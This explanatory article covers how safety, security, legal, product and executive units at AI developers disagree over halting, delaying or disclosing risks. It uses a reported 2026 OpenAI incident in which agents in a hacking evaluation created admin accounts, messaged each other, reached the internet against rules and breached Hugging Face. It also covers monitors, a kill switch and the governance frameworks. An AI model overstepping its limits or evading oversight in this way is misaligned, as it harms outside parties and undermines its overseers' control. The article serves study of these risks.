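# Disagreement between safety teams and other units at AI developers over escalating risks

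## What is an escalation decision, and which units advise on it?

An escalation decision is a choice about whether to pass a warning sign to people with more authority, and whether those people should stop or postpone something or tell somebody. At companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, several groups share responsibility for risk. Researchers train and test the models, safety teams study how a model might cause harm, security teams guard the company's computers and secrets, and lawyers, product managers and executives have other responsibilities. These groups often disagree about how serious a warning sign is and what to do about it. Escalation decisions drew wide public attention in 2026, mainly because of a run of incidents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in which AI agents (models that act through software tools with little supervision) did things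 nobody had asked them to do.

### One alert

On July 19, 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by accounts tied to Artifactory, a server from which the company's agents could fetch software packages. According to OpenAI's August technical report, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The responders stopped the active test runs and, early on July 20, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. They then found login credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had announced a break-in on July 16. When the two companies compared their evidence, it looked very much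 as if OpenAI's own agents were the intruders.

By then the response involved more than the security staff. Teams from across the company reported to the executive leadership, with outside lawyers available. OpenAI told the public on July 21. According to the notice it posted that day and later updated (OpenAI, 2026), a committee of the board oversees the review. On July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It also delayed training runs for its most advanced models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Employees interviewed for DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprinted New York Times story, said that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Sam Altman,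 the chief executive, was not closely involved.

### Halt, delay and disclosure

Escalation means passing a suspected risk to people with more authority, or outside the company, so that they can act on it. It can start without any alert. For example, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff report safety concerns, anonymously if they wish, and forbids retaliation against those who report in good faith.

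The people who receive the warning can order a halt to a test, a training run or a service that is already under way. They can order a delay to a release or a run that has not begun. They can also disclose a risk or an incident to an affected party, an authority or the public. The July alert led to all three, but a sensible adviser may want one and oppose another, because each burdens different people.

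A halt affects researchers first. OpenAI uses tests like ExploitGym to work out what safeguards a model needs before release, so ending a test early leaves the company knowing less about the model. Halts can also disrupt work that was not involved in the incident. After July 20, OpenAI at first denied outbound network access to every workload in the affected research environment. Halting too late harms outsiders, as it did Hugging Face. But a halt can be short. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models in September, after one of them reached the internet through a configuration error, and resumed on October 1, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

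*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November 2026 that cuts a research job off from its model within 35 seconds of an order to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a person or a system still has to give that order. OpenAI has not published how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms, so outsiders cannot yet judge how much harm mistaken halts do.

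A delay hurts waiting customers, investors, and the commercial units whose targets depend on a launch, and the sums can be large. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reported that OpenAI's executives were preparing a possible stock market listing to help finance billions in spending when the Hugging Face incident became public. In September the company nevertheless shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns that its researchers had raised. Releasing an unsafe model on time puts its users at risk, along with people who never chose to use it.

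Disclosure involves a separate decision for each audience. In April 2023, OpenAI's leaders told staff and the board that a hacker had got into the company, but didn't tell the public or the FBI, according to Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024). They reasoned that the hacker had not touched user or partner data and had no ties to a foreign government. After an OpenAI AI hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July 2026 and the public the next day, and a spokesperson said it had also informed law enforcement, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI AI Hacked Hugging Face In Hours, Attack Could've Taken Humans Weeks*.

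Telling people about a risk can bring lawsuits and bad press, and it can help attackers if the announcement describes an unrepaired flaw. For flaws in other companies' software, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* therefore lists circumstances that justify publishing, such as the vendor's permission or credible evidence that someone is already exploiting the flaw. Outside rules sometimes limit the choice further. OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that these reports go to authorities, not to the public.

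### The units and what they stand to lose

OpenAI described the work of its technical teams at length in its accounts of the July incident, but barely described the work of its product, sales and communications staff. For those units, the table lists the duties they usually have at a technology company.

| Unit | Sees first | Answers for | Loses by a false alarm | Loses by a missed alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
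| Evaluation and research | Odd behaviour in a test or training run | Sound measurements, progress on the model | A spoiled run and wasted computing time | A worthless result, or damage that began in its own test |
| Alignment and safety | Signs of deception, cheating or misuse | Limiting harm from the model | Credibility for the next warning | The harm it exists to prevent |
| Security | Alerts from monitoring tools, tips from outside hackers | The company's systems and secrets | Staff time, goodwill among researchers whose work it blocks | A break-in or a theft |
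| Product and sales | Customers' complaints, slipping dates | Launches, users, revenue | A late launch, customers who leave | A product it has to withdraw |
| Legal | Claims, contracts, letters from regulators | Compliance and liability | An admission the company did not need to make | A missed reporting deadline, a lawsuit |
| Policy and communications | Questions from governments and the press | The company's standing with both | Public alarm over nothing | Outsiders who tell the story first |
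| Executives | Summaries from everyone else | The company as a whole | Time against rivals | Blame for the whole outcome |
| Board | What executives choose to report | Oversight of the executives | Friction with management | A failure of oversight |

An adviser's action threshold is the probability of harm above which they recommend acting. A unit that suffers mostly from false alarms will have a higher threshold than one that suffers mostly from missed risks. Two competent people can estimate the same probability of harm from the same evidence and still disagree about whether to act because their thresholds differ.

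Safety staff sometimes claim to see danger first. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter after OpenAI dismissed them in the autumn of 2026, that "Those of us who work on safety see risks before anyone else." This is plausible for a model's habits and motives, which alignment researchers study full time. It does not fit what happened on July 19, when the first sign was a burst of odd account activity on a cybersecurity tool.

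Safety and security are also different interests. A safety researcher may need to discuss a model's weaknesses with outside experts, while a security officer has to keep the model's design from leaking. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, describes OpenAI's security team asking those same three researchers to unlock their personal phones, on suspicion of leaking design secrets to an outside safety researcher.

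Lawyers can help establish the facts as well as judge them. In July, technical experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, assisted OpenAI's outside counsel. American companies often hire investigators through counsel, partly because this may keep the findings confidential in court.

A person's unit also doesn't always predict the argument they will make. Months before the breach, according to the Times story in DT Next, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives gave the answer one would expect from a product manager, that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Executives have to weigh every unit's concerns at once, and a release date is more definite than a risk.

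Two other bodies at OpenAI cover all the units. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) consists of internal safety leaders who make recommendations to the leadership. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security practice.

### Field and central teams

A field team works directly with the model, the test, the alert or the user's account. A central team, such as incident response, legal, policy or the executive group, has a company-wide function and receives reports from field teams. Field teams know the details, while central teams are more likely to know what else is going on, and understanding a warning often requires both.

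In late May 2026, for example, a team inside OpenAI noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents on the Artifactory server, and also saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. OpenAI later acknowledged that when the server failed in early July, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. Something similar happened on July 17, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in there had affected OpenAI's own data. Two days later, responders were looking at traces of the culprit but had no reason yet to connect them with Hugging Face.

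Whether a team is a field team or a central team depends on the particular risk. Security staff are the field team when they receive an intrusion alert, and a central team when an evaluation researcher reports that a model has been behaving strangely. Alignment researchers are the field team when they read a model's written reasoning, but a central team when a colleague who reviews user accounts asks them whether a pattern of misuse is new. Lawyers are a central team for nearly every risk, but they become the field team when a regulator writes to them directly.

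Companies tend to write their procedures around one kind of incident, and each kind has its own chain of people. OpenAI concluded after July that agents' behaviour does not always fit the existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that responding to it may require alignment, safety, security and training specialists to work together. A team that usually leads the response may then have to rely for facts on people who normally report to it.

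### How anyone outside knows

Most public knowledge of these decisions comes from people with a stake in them. Company incident reports are the most detailed source, and in the United States they are largely voluntary. The newsletter Platformer noted that nothing required OpenAI to publish as much as it did about July's events. Companies can also choose what a voluntary report covers. OpenAI limited its report to technical lessons and left its handling of alignment incidents, the subject most relevant to escalation, to a separate review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the length of OpenAI's report as 37 pages, compared with 91 for a parallel study by two independent research groups.

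That study is more independent but narrow. METR and Redwood Research (2026) had three people on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and focused on July 7 to 13. The study did not cover earlier incidents in training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, so it is a good source on what the agents did but a poor one on who told whom in May or on July 19.

Hindsight distorts both reports and news stories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to a June 27 alert, after which on-call staff decided that the test could continue. Readers who know about the break-in will see that alert as a warning, but the on-call staff had to judge it without that knowledge. Companies can also benefit from hindsight. OpenAI stated that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the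 breach, but it also said that, while investigating, it had tuned its monitor to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. If the system behind the claim shares that tuning, its success on the July records is rather weak evidence that it would catch an unforeseen problem.

Leaked messages and unnamed sources can reveal what companies leave out, but readers see only the messages that somebody chose to share. The outlet may also have its own interests. The New York Times, which reported the ignored e-mails, is suing OpenAI over copyright and said so in the story. Companies also dispute such reports without saying what is wrong with them. According to The Straits Times, a spokeswoman told Reuters that its account of July contained "several inaccuracies" but did not answer when asked to describe them. Two unnamed sources in that account dated the agent's escape attempt to about July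 9, which closely matches the report OpenAI later published. The two accounts differ on when the companies first made contact about the hack. Reuters put it at around July 20, while OpenAI says it wrote to Hugging Face as a customer on July 17. Sometimes even a basic fact stays in dispute, such as whether a team still exists. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, and that OpenAI replied that the team remains.

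A legal complaint sets out what one side hopes to prove, so it is weaker evidence than its official form suggests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Sworn testimony and internal documents, which may emerge later in a case, deserve more weight, although lawyers choose the questions and the extracts.

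Former employees are often the best-informed sources, but they also often have the most to defend. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed say that they followed the company's norms at the time. OpenAI says that they broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation found a breach of trust that went beyond what their letter describes, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company added that it generally keeps employment matters private, which leaves outsiders without records to check either account against.

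All of these sources are biased in which cases they capture. If a researcher raises a concern and an executive agrees to stop the test, no one leaks the story or sues. Disputes that are settled or lost quietly also go unrecorded. The 2023 intrusion became public only in July 2024, when *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) described it as "previously undisclosed". The public learned that OpenAI's agents had written to outside websites after independent researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed this, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports. The known cases can therefore show how disagreements between units unfold, but not how often safety advice is followed.

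## Why do competent units give opposed advice on the same risk?

Two people can disagree about whether to halt a test because they know different things or because they stand to lose different things. Comparing notes may settle the first kind of disagreement but won't settle the second. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, since a manager who hasn't heard about a danger and one who has heard but isn't very concerned both advise carrying on. Simple arithmetic helps to distinguish them.

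### When sharing information ends a dispute

Suppose that letting a test continue will lead to a loss L with probability p, and that halting it prevents that loss but causes a certain loss C. Continuing has an expected loss of p × L, so halting has the smaller expected loss whenever p is greater than C/L. This ratio is the action threshold of anyone who accepts those figures for C and L.

In an invented example, an AI developer is testing how well its agents can break into practice computers. In the past, 2 in every 100 such tests have turned dangerous, so the odds of danger are 2 to 98. A monitoring tool then raises an alert that is eight times as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. Multiplying by eight gives odds of 16 to 98, a probability of 14%. Another team has seen the agents writing to a server they had no reason to use, which is five times as likely if the danger is real.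 Anyone who knows about both observations can multiply again by five and get 80 to 98, or 45%. The second multiplication is only right if the signals are independent, meaning that once you know whether the danger is real, seeing one signal doesn't change the probability of the other.

Halting would cost $1 million. A product manager thinks an escape would cost the company $5 million in repairs and lost sales, so she would halt if the chance of an escape were above 20%. A lawyer adds the claims that injured outsiders might bring and arrives at $20 million, so he would halt if the chance were above 5%.

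| Adviser | Knows only about the alert (14%) | Knows about both signals (45%) |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager, acts above 20% | Continue | Halt |
| Lawyer, acts above 5% | Halt | Halt |

Suppose the manager knows only about the alert and advises continuing, while the lawyer has heard from both teams and advises halting. When the lawyer tells the manager what the other team saw, her estimate rises from 14% to 45% and she changes her advice. Sharing the information ends the dispute, even though she still thinks he has overstated the loss by a factor of four.

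Now suppose that neither of them has heard from the other team. Both put the danger at 14%, but they still give opposite advice because they disagree about whether an escape would cost $5 million or $20 million. Reviewing the alert together would not resolve that disagreement.

The manager and the lawyer agree in the other two pairings. Both advise halting when the manager knows about both signals and the lawyer knows only about the alert, and also when both know everything.

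New information can also start a dispute. Before the alert, the manager and the lawyer both put the danger at 2% and would both have let the test run. The alert raised their shared estimate to 14%, which is between their thresholds of 5% and 20%, so they disagreed. A reassuring fact that is five times as likely if the agents are harmless as if they are not would lower the estimate to 3%, and they would agree again. They would also agree if new information raised the estimate above 20%.

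OpenAI's record in 2026 seems to contain both kinds of dispute, those that come from differences in information and those about stakes. The team that noticed agents leaving messages for one another in May knew something that the leaders handling the server failure in July did not, so the two groups could have given different advice even with the same priorities. The executives who received an emailed warning about monitoring had read it when they replied that the tests had to move quickly, so their answer was, at least on its face, about stakes.

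When units disagree because their stakes differ, making it cheaper to halt may help more than further discussion. If the developer in the example could stop its test for $500,000, the thresholds would fall to 10% and 2.5%, and at 14% both advisers would recommend stopping. But if the agents had already copied themselves elsewhere, so that halting would prevent only half the loss, the original thresholds would double to 40% and 10%.

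Both advisers may also be leaving something out. The lawyer counts what outsiders could claim from the company, which may be much less than what they would suffer. Someone who estimated the whole loss at $100 million would act if its probability were above 1%. If not running the test also cost $1 million, that person would have advised against starting it.

### Why advisers with a stake say less than they know

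An executive could ask each adviser for a probability and a loss to find out what kind of dispute they are having. But an adviser who cares about the decision has a reason to distort the answer. In the example, the lawyer at 14% wants a halt that the manager will not support. If he told her the alert was sixteen times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, instead of eight, the manager's estimate would rise to 25% and she would support the halt. She knows he has this incentive and may discount whatever he tells her.

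*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much an adviser in this position can credibly convey. In the standard version of the model, a situation's true severity is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The adviser sees it, but the executive does not. The executive picks a response on the same scale, where 0 might mean carrying on as before and 1 shutting everything down. She wants the response to equal the severity, while the adviser wants it to be higher by an amount b, his bias. Each of them loses the square of the distance between the response and the one they wanted. The adviser faces no direct penalty for what he says, and the executive cannot check it.

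With a small bias of b = 0.05, an adviser who saw 0.50 would report 0.55 if the executive believed every number she heard. If she learned to subtract 0.05, he would have to report 0.60 to get what he wanted, and so on without end, so exact numbers would stop being informative. Rough categories can still be informative, because moving up a whole category would produce a bigger response than even a biased adviser wants. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the adviser reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

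The number of intervals can be at most N, the largest whole number for which 2N(N−1)b is below 1. With b = 0.05, three intervals give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so the adviser has three messages. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives a formula for the lengths of the intervals, which here are 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. One could label them "minor" (up to 0.13), "moderate" (0.13 to 0.47) and "severe" (above 0.47). The executive responds to each with the middle of its interval, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. The border between "moderate" and "severe" is at 0.47 because an adviser who sees exactly that value would like a response of 0.52, halfway between 0.30 and 0.73, and so has no reason to prefer either word.

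"Severe" covers more than half the scale. A near-catastrophe at 0.95 gets the same response as a problem at 0.50, because the adviser has no stronger word that the executive would believe. The pattern reverses for a unit that wants less caution than the executive. "Fine" then covers slightly more than the lower half of the scale, and only reports of the gravest risks are precise. An executive therefore learns much more when a product team calls its own launch dangerous than when it says all is well.

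With b = 0.3, even two messages are too many, because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.3 is 1.2, which is above the limit of 1. The adviser therefore sends the same message whatever he sees, and the executive learns nothing by asking. The same is true whenever b is 0.25 or more.

Below that limit, crude advice is still useful. By Jain and Roy's formulas, three messages at b = 0.05 cut the executive's average squared error by about four fifths, from 0.083 if she hears nothing to 0.016. The adviser would also be better off if he could say more. The executive's justified suspicion causes the loss, and it hurts an honest adviser with a known bias as much as a manipulative one.

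Jain and Roy add the case where news changes an adviser's bias. In their example, a company's headquarters sets the capacity of a new product line on the advice of a regional manager, who likes running a large division. A study forecasting strong demand makes her want even more capacity than headquarters does, so her account of local conditions becomes less believable even though those conditions haven't changed. In one of their cases, she can credibly draw five distinctions after bad news about demand and none after good news. A public launch date at an AI developer could plausibly have the same effect. Once executives have announced it, the product team has more to lose from a delay, so its reports on the model's faults deserve less trust than before.

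In experiments, people reveal more than the theory predicts. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had pairs of participants play a simplified version for points. The adviser saw one of five numbers (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message to the other player, who had to guess the number. The adviser earned most when the guess was a set amount too high. As that amount grew, messages carried less information, as the theory predicts. But messages still carried some information when the amount was 4, where the theory predicts none. Advisers who sent the message "5" had on average seen 3.25, so a player who knew the group's habits could still learn something from an exaggerated report. Some advisers always told the truth, and some players always believed the message. Cai and Wang found no clear movement towards the theoretical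 result over 31 rounds.

Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, tested whether this extra honesty comes from a preference for telling the truth or from how people reason about each other. They found that most truthful messages were also the adviser's best move, given the adviser's beliefs. If that holds in companies, candour depends partly on how advisers expect the listener to react, and executives can influence that expectation.

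Language models disclose even more. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as advisers with biases from 0.01 to 0.12. On a scale from 0 (the message conveys nothing) to 1 (it conveys everything), the models averaged between 0.82 and 0.96, while the theoretical best ranged from 0.18 to 0.53. They mostly reported the true number plus their bias, which a listener can subtract. The models' stakes existed only as a payoff rule in a prompt, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would report on something that training had led it to pursue.

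Part of the pessimism in Crawford and Sobel's result also comes from allowing only one message. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes work by Krishna and Morgan showing that a two-way conversation followed by one more message can nearly always do better, and other work in which an impartial mediator carries the messages. In addition, anyone with the time and access can check much of the evidence at an AI developer. An adviser can choose which logs to show but can't easily invent them.

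### The case for opposed advocates

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, gave a reason to appoint people to argue each side instead of trying to avoid bias by finding neutral advisers. Their argument is about the effort of finding evidence, while Crawford and Sobel's is about how advisers report it.

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains the reasoning. A company tends to reward people according to its decisions, because everyone can see those, while it cannot easily tell how hard an analyst looked or prove how good her evidence was. If one analyst is asked to look for reasons both to delay a release and to bring it forward, and she finds good evidence on both sides, the evidence cancels out and the company keeps its existing date, as it would if she had found nothing.

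An example with invented numbers shows why rewarding a single analyst for changing the date works badly. Suppose each search has a 50% chance of finding something. If the analyst looks only for dangers, she has a 50% chance of moving the date. If she also looks for reassurance, opposite findings cancel out, and the chance that exactly one search succeeds is still 50%. The second search takes work but doesn't improve her chance of a reward, so she won't do it, however large the bonus. If the two searches instead go to two people, each rewarded if the date moves their way, each has a 25% chance of a reward by searching and none by not searching, so both have a reason to work.

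On this view, a safety team that always argues for delay and a product team that always argues for release may both be doing their jobs properly, and an executive who wants them to "be balanced" could get less evidence from both.

Beniers and colleagues show that when the advocates search at the same time, one side's early success can discourage the other, which can then hope at best to preserve the existing plan. The company must then reward that outcome too, so it rewards some luck as well as effort. If the advocates search in turn, as when a spending ministry submits its budget before the finance ministry attacks it, the company can base the second advocate's reward on what the first one found. Searching in turn takes longer or leaves some evidence undiscovered, which is tolerable for a release in three months but much less so for an agent that is already on the internet.

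The argument also rests on assumptions that an AI developer may not meet. In Beniers and colleagues' version, advocates cannot forge or conceal evidence. Real advocates can at least conceal it, and they may spend their time on persuasion that informs nobody. Vaccari (2026) gives the example of a manager who diverts resources from productive work to preparing misleading performance reports. The two sides also need comparable rewards. Safety staff who hold shares in a company whose value rises with every launch are poorly rewarded for advocating delay.

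### Why some people say nothing

An executive can allow for bias in a report, but not if staff report nothing. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) argue that powerful forces in many organisations lead employees to withhold information about problems. In a shorter account, *Sounds of Silence*, they trace the habit largely to managers, who feel threatened by bad news, especially from subordinates, and often assume that staff are self-interested, that senior management knows best and that agreement is a sign that the organisation is healthy. Employees conclude that speaking up is dangerous, pointless, or both.

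Morrison and Milliken report a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought that their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. Among the working MBA students they interviewed, 85% had at some time felt unable to raise a concern. These figures are suggestive, but they describe businesses in general around 2000, and a single occasion was enough to count towards the 85%. NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence* (2015) summarises a small study of 40 employees at knowledge companies. Most had concerns they had not raised with their supervisors, and the belief that speaking up would make no difference ranked third among the reasons.

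*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) points out that silence can make sense for an employee while it damages the organisation. She weighs the personal risk of speaking up against the harm she might prevent, multiplied by the chance that anyone will listen. If she thinks executives act on one warning in ten, she will speak only when the danger seems ten times as probable as it would need to be if they always acted. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns forbids retaliation, which lowers the personal risk but does not address an employee's expectation that she will be ignored.

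Silence does further damage when managers take it for agreement. Suppose the team that saw the strange server activity in the earlier example says nothing. An executive might assume that a worried team would have spoken up, and lower her estimate below 14%, when knowing what the team saw would have raised it to 45%.

Staff often judge the risk of speaking up from hearsay. Morrison and Milliken describe how, when an employee dissents and then misses a promotion, colleagues who hear about it through gossip can take it as proof that the company punishes dissent, whatever the real reason. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 could have the same effect even if the company's account is entirely correct, because most colleagues will never see the evidence.

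### Are safety staff always the more alarmed?

Safety staff can have reasons to advise either halting or continuing. In the threshold model, people who answer for harm will tend to count a larger L, which gives some support to the usual picture of worried safety staff and impatient managers. But false alarms also hurt safety staff, mainly by reducing their credibility. Suppose a safety researcher agrees with the lawyer that an escape would cost $20 million, but estimates that another false alarm would do $3 million of damage to her team's influence, on top of the $1 million for the halt. At a 14% chance of an escape, a halt has an 86% chance of being a false alarm, so on average it costs 1 + 0.86 × 3, or about $3.6 million. Continuing costs an average of 0.14 × 20, or $2.8 million. She would agree with the product manager and advise continuing until the chance of an escape passed about 17%.

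Daily contact with anomalies can also make people take them less seriously. Psychologists have found that people respond differently to the same risk depending on whether they read about it or live with it. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) illustrates this with a choice between losing 3 for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Here C/L is 9.4% and p is 10%, so the certain loss is slightly better. Most people who read about the gamble accept the certain loss. Most people who learn the odds by repeatedly trying each option choose the gamble, as though the rare loss hardly mattered. Across many experiments in which people sampled freely before choosing between a risky and a safe option, choices differed by an average of 18.7 percentage points between the two ways of learning.

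Competent units can give opposed advice partly because a short run of experience often contains no disasters. A responder who has handled 20 alerts, each with a 5% chance of being real, has about a 36% chance of never having met a real one. If she hasn't, the next alert looks to her like another false one. A central team reading a one-page summary of that alert has no such history, and may give the frightening possibility more weight than it deserves. *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* gives the similar example of vaccination, where parents who read about a rare side effect worry more than doctors who have given the injection many times.

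So field staff may well be the calmer party. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue after the June 2026 alert were closer to the test than any executive, and before the Challenger launch in 1986 people at NASA had grown used to damage in the rocket's seals. Neither example proves that habit caused the calm, since staff may also stay calm because they know more, like the doctors in the vaccination example, who are usually right.

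Experience can have the opposite effect once it includes a disaster. Hertwig and Wulff contrast South Koreans' indifference to North Korean missile tests, after decades without consequences, with the country's fast response to COVID-19. Many observers attribute that speed to the country's botched response to an earlier virus, MERS, in 2015. By the same reasoning, responders who lived through the Hugging Face break-in may now be quicker to halt a test than executives who read the report. Most of the research uses small gambles with money, though, and a trained responder with good statistics can draw on both the statistics and her own experience.

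A person's job title therefore doesn't predict well whether they will be alarmed. It helps more to know how many similar alerts they have seen, how those alerts turned out, and how much another false one would hurt them.

### What the models leave out

The threshold model needs a starting probability and a figure for how much each signal should change it. A security team may have both for a familiar kind of intrusion. When a new AI model does something no model has done before, there are no past cases to count, so a figure like "eight times more likely" is a guess.

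Two engineers can also agree on the facts and the stakes but disagree about what an alert means. If one of them thinks the alert is only twice as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, the 2% rises to about 4%, and even someone with the lawyer's 5% threshold would carry on. Sharing the logs won't help, since both engineers already have them. Somebody has to explain why the behaviour matters. OpenAI admitted that its leaders in July neither knew about the agents' message board nor grasped its significance. A better reporting line would have fixed only the first of these failures.

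In Crawford and Sobel's model, an adviser deals with an executive only once. Colleagues work together for years, so a reputation for honesty is valuable. Blume and colleagues mention a model by Olszewski in which an adviser who cares enough about seeming honest reveals everything. But repeated dealings can also do harm, because if a safety researcher's last three warnings were not borne out, others may ignore her fourth even if it is correct.

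Putting every loss into dollars makes it possible to compare them, but some duties apply regardless of the result. A company that must report a serious breach within five days has to do so even if the cost exceeds the expected benefit. Many people would also refuse to set a price at which a risk to somebody's life becomes acceptable.

Someone must also have the authority to act on the arithmetic. When the manager and the lawyer both put the risk at 14%, whether the test continues depends on whose threshold the company uses.

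## Who decides when the advice conflicts?

At the largest AI developers, the chief executive or a small group of senior people makes the final decision on releasing a model. The companies set this out in safety frameworks, public documents that explain how they will handle the most serious risks. The frameworks are much vaguer about who settles an argument over a test that is already running, which is how the trouble at Hugging Face began.

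### Releasing a model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out serious cyberattacks, or speed up AI research so much that people lose track of it. Before a release, staff test the model and send a report to the Safety Advisory Group, which judges how capable the model is and whether its safeguards are good enough. The group can ask for more evidence, or it can recommend going ahead, strengthening the safeguards, or limiting the release. The chief executive or a designee then decides.

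SAG can't block a release by withholding its opinion, because the framework allows leadership to decide without it. Leadership also appoints SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. The framework doesn't provide for minority opinions, so a member who is overruled within SAG has no guaranteed way to take her view to the chief executive.

SAG decides a few things itself. It approves the company's accounts of how a capability could lead to disaster, and in doubtful cases it decides whether the framework covers a model. The second power matters because a model outside the framework needs no recommendation. Other decisions never reach SAG. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said its platform safety teams monitor how people use its models and take enforcement action when needed.

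The board is above the chief executive. The SSC can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary". Jay Peters of The Verge wrote in 2024 that the SSC itself would have the authority to delay launches. The 2025 framework mentions only the board's power to reverse decisions, so it is unclear whether the SSC could stop a launch alone. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements. It makes the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that supplies the models in the European Union, responsible for overseeing systemic risk for EU purposes. Neither framework explains what would happen if the two boards disagreed.

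In the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI planned for SAG to help both the leadership and the board prepare for safety decisions. In the 2025 version, SAG sends its recommendations to the leadership, and the board sees what it asks for or what executives choose to show it.

OpenAI promises to document the reports SAG receives, SAG's decision and its reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, unless the information is highly sensitive. For major releases, the company also promises to publish its reasoning. The 2026 framework adds a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable circumstances in which the justification would no longer hold. Neither framework specifically requires leadership to record why it rejected SAG's advice. An employee who wanted a delay could therefore learn that SAG had recommended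 one, but not why the chief executive rejected the recommendation.

### The rewrite that began in August 2026

Constantin (2026) reported on August 18, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said this was because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it first drew up in 2023.

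One of those thresholds had become awkward. The 2025 framework classes a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In 2025 it had not specified any, because it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused the Astra work that did not meet new, stricter security requirements. OpenAI did not announce a halt to all development of Astra.

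Whether this followed the rule is debatable. In its May framework, OpenAI wrote that it had sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule that out. If it had done the same with Astra, the halt would have applied. But OpenAI called its assessment preliminary, and it could argue that the stricter requirements were the safeguards the rule called for. A safety researcher and a product manager could each have cited the company's own documents to defend their side. Leadership would have decided, subject only to the board.

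No complete replacement appears to have been published by late November 2026, but OpenAI has described parts of one. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, about how much risk an activity carries. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release.

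These reviews add decision points during development, where the 2025 framework had few, but it is less clear who makes the decisions. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the SSC. If "may" means that someone chooses which cases SAG sees, that person has a good deal of power over the outcome.

### The rules at other companies

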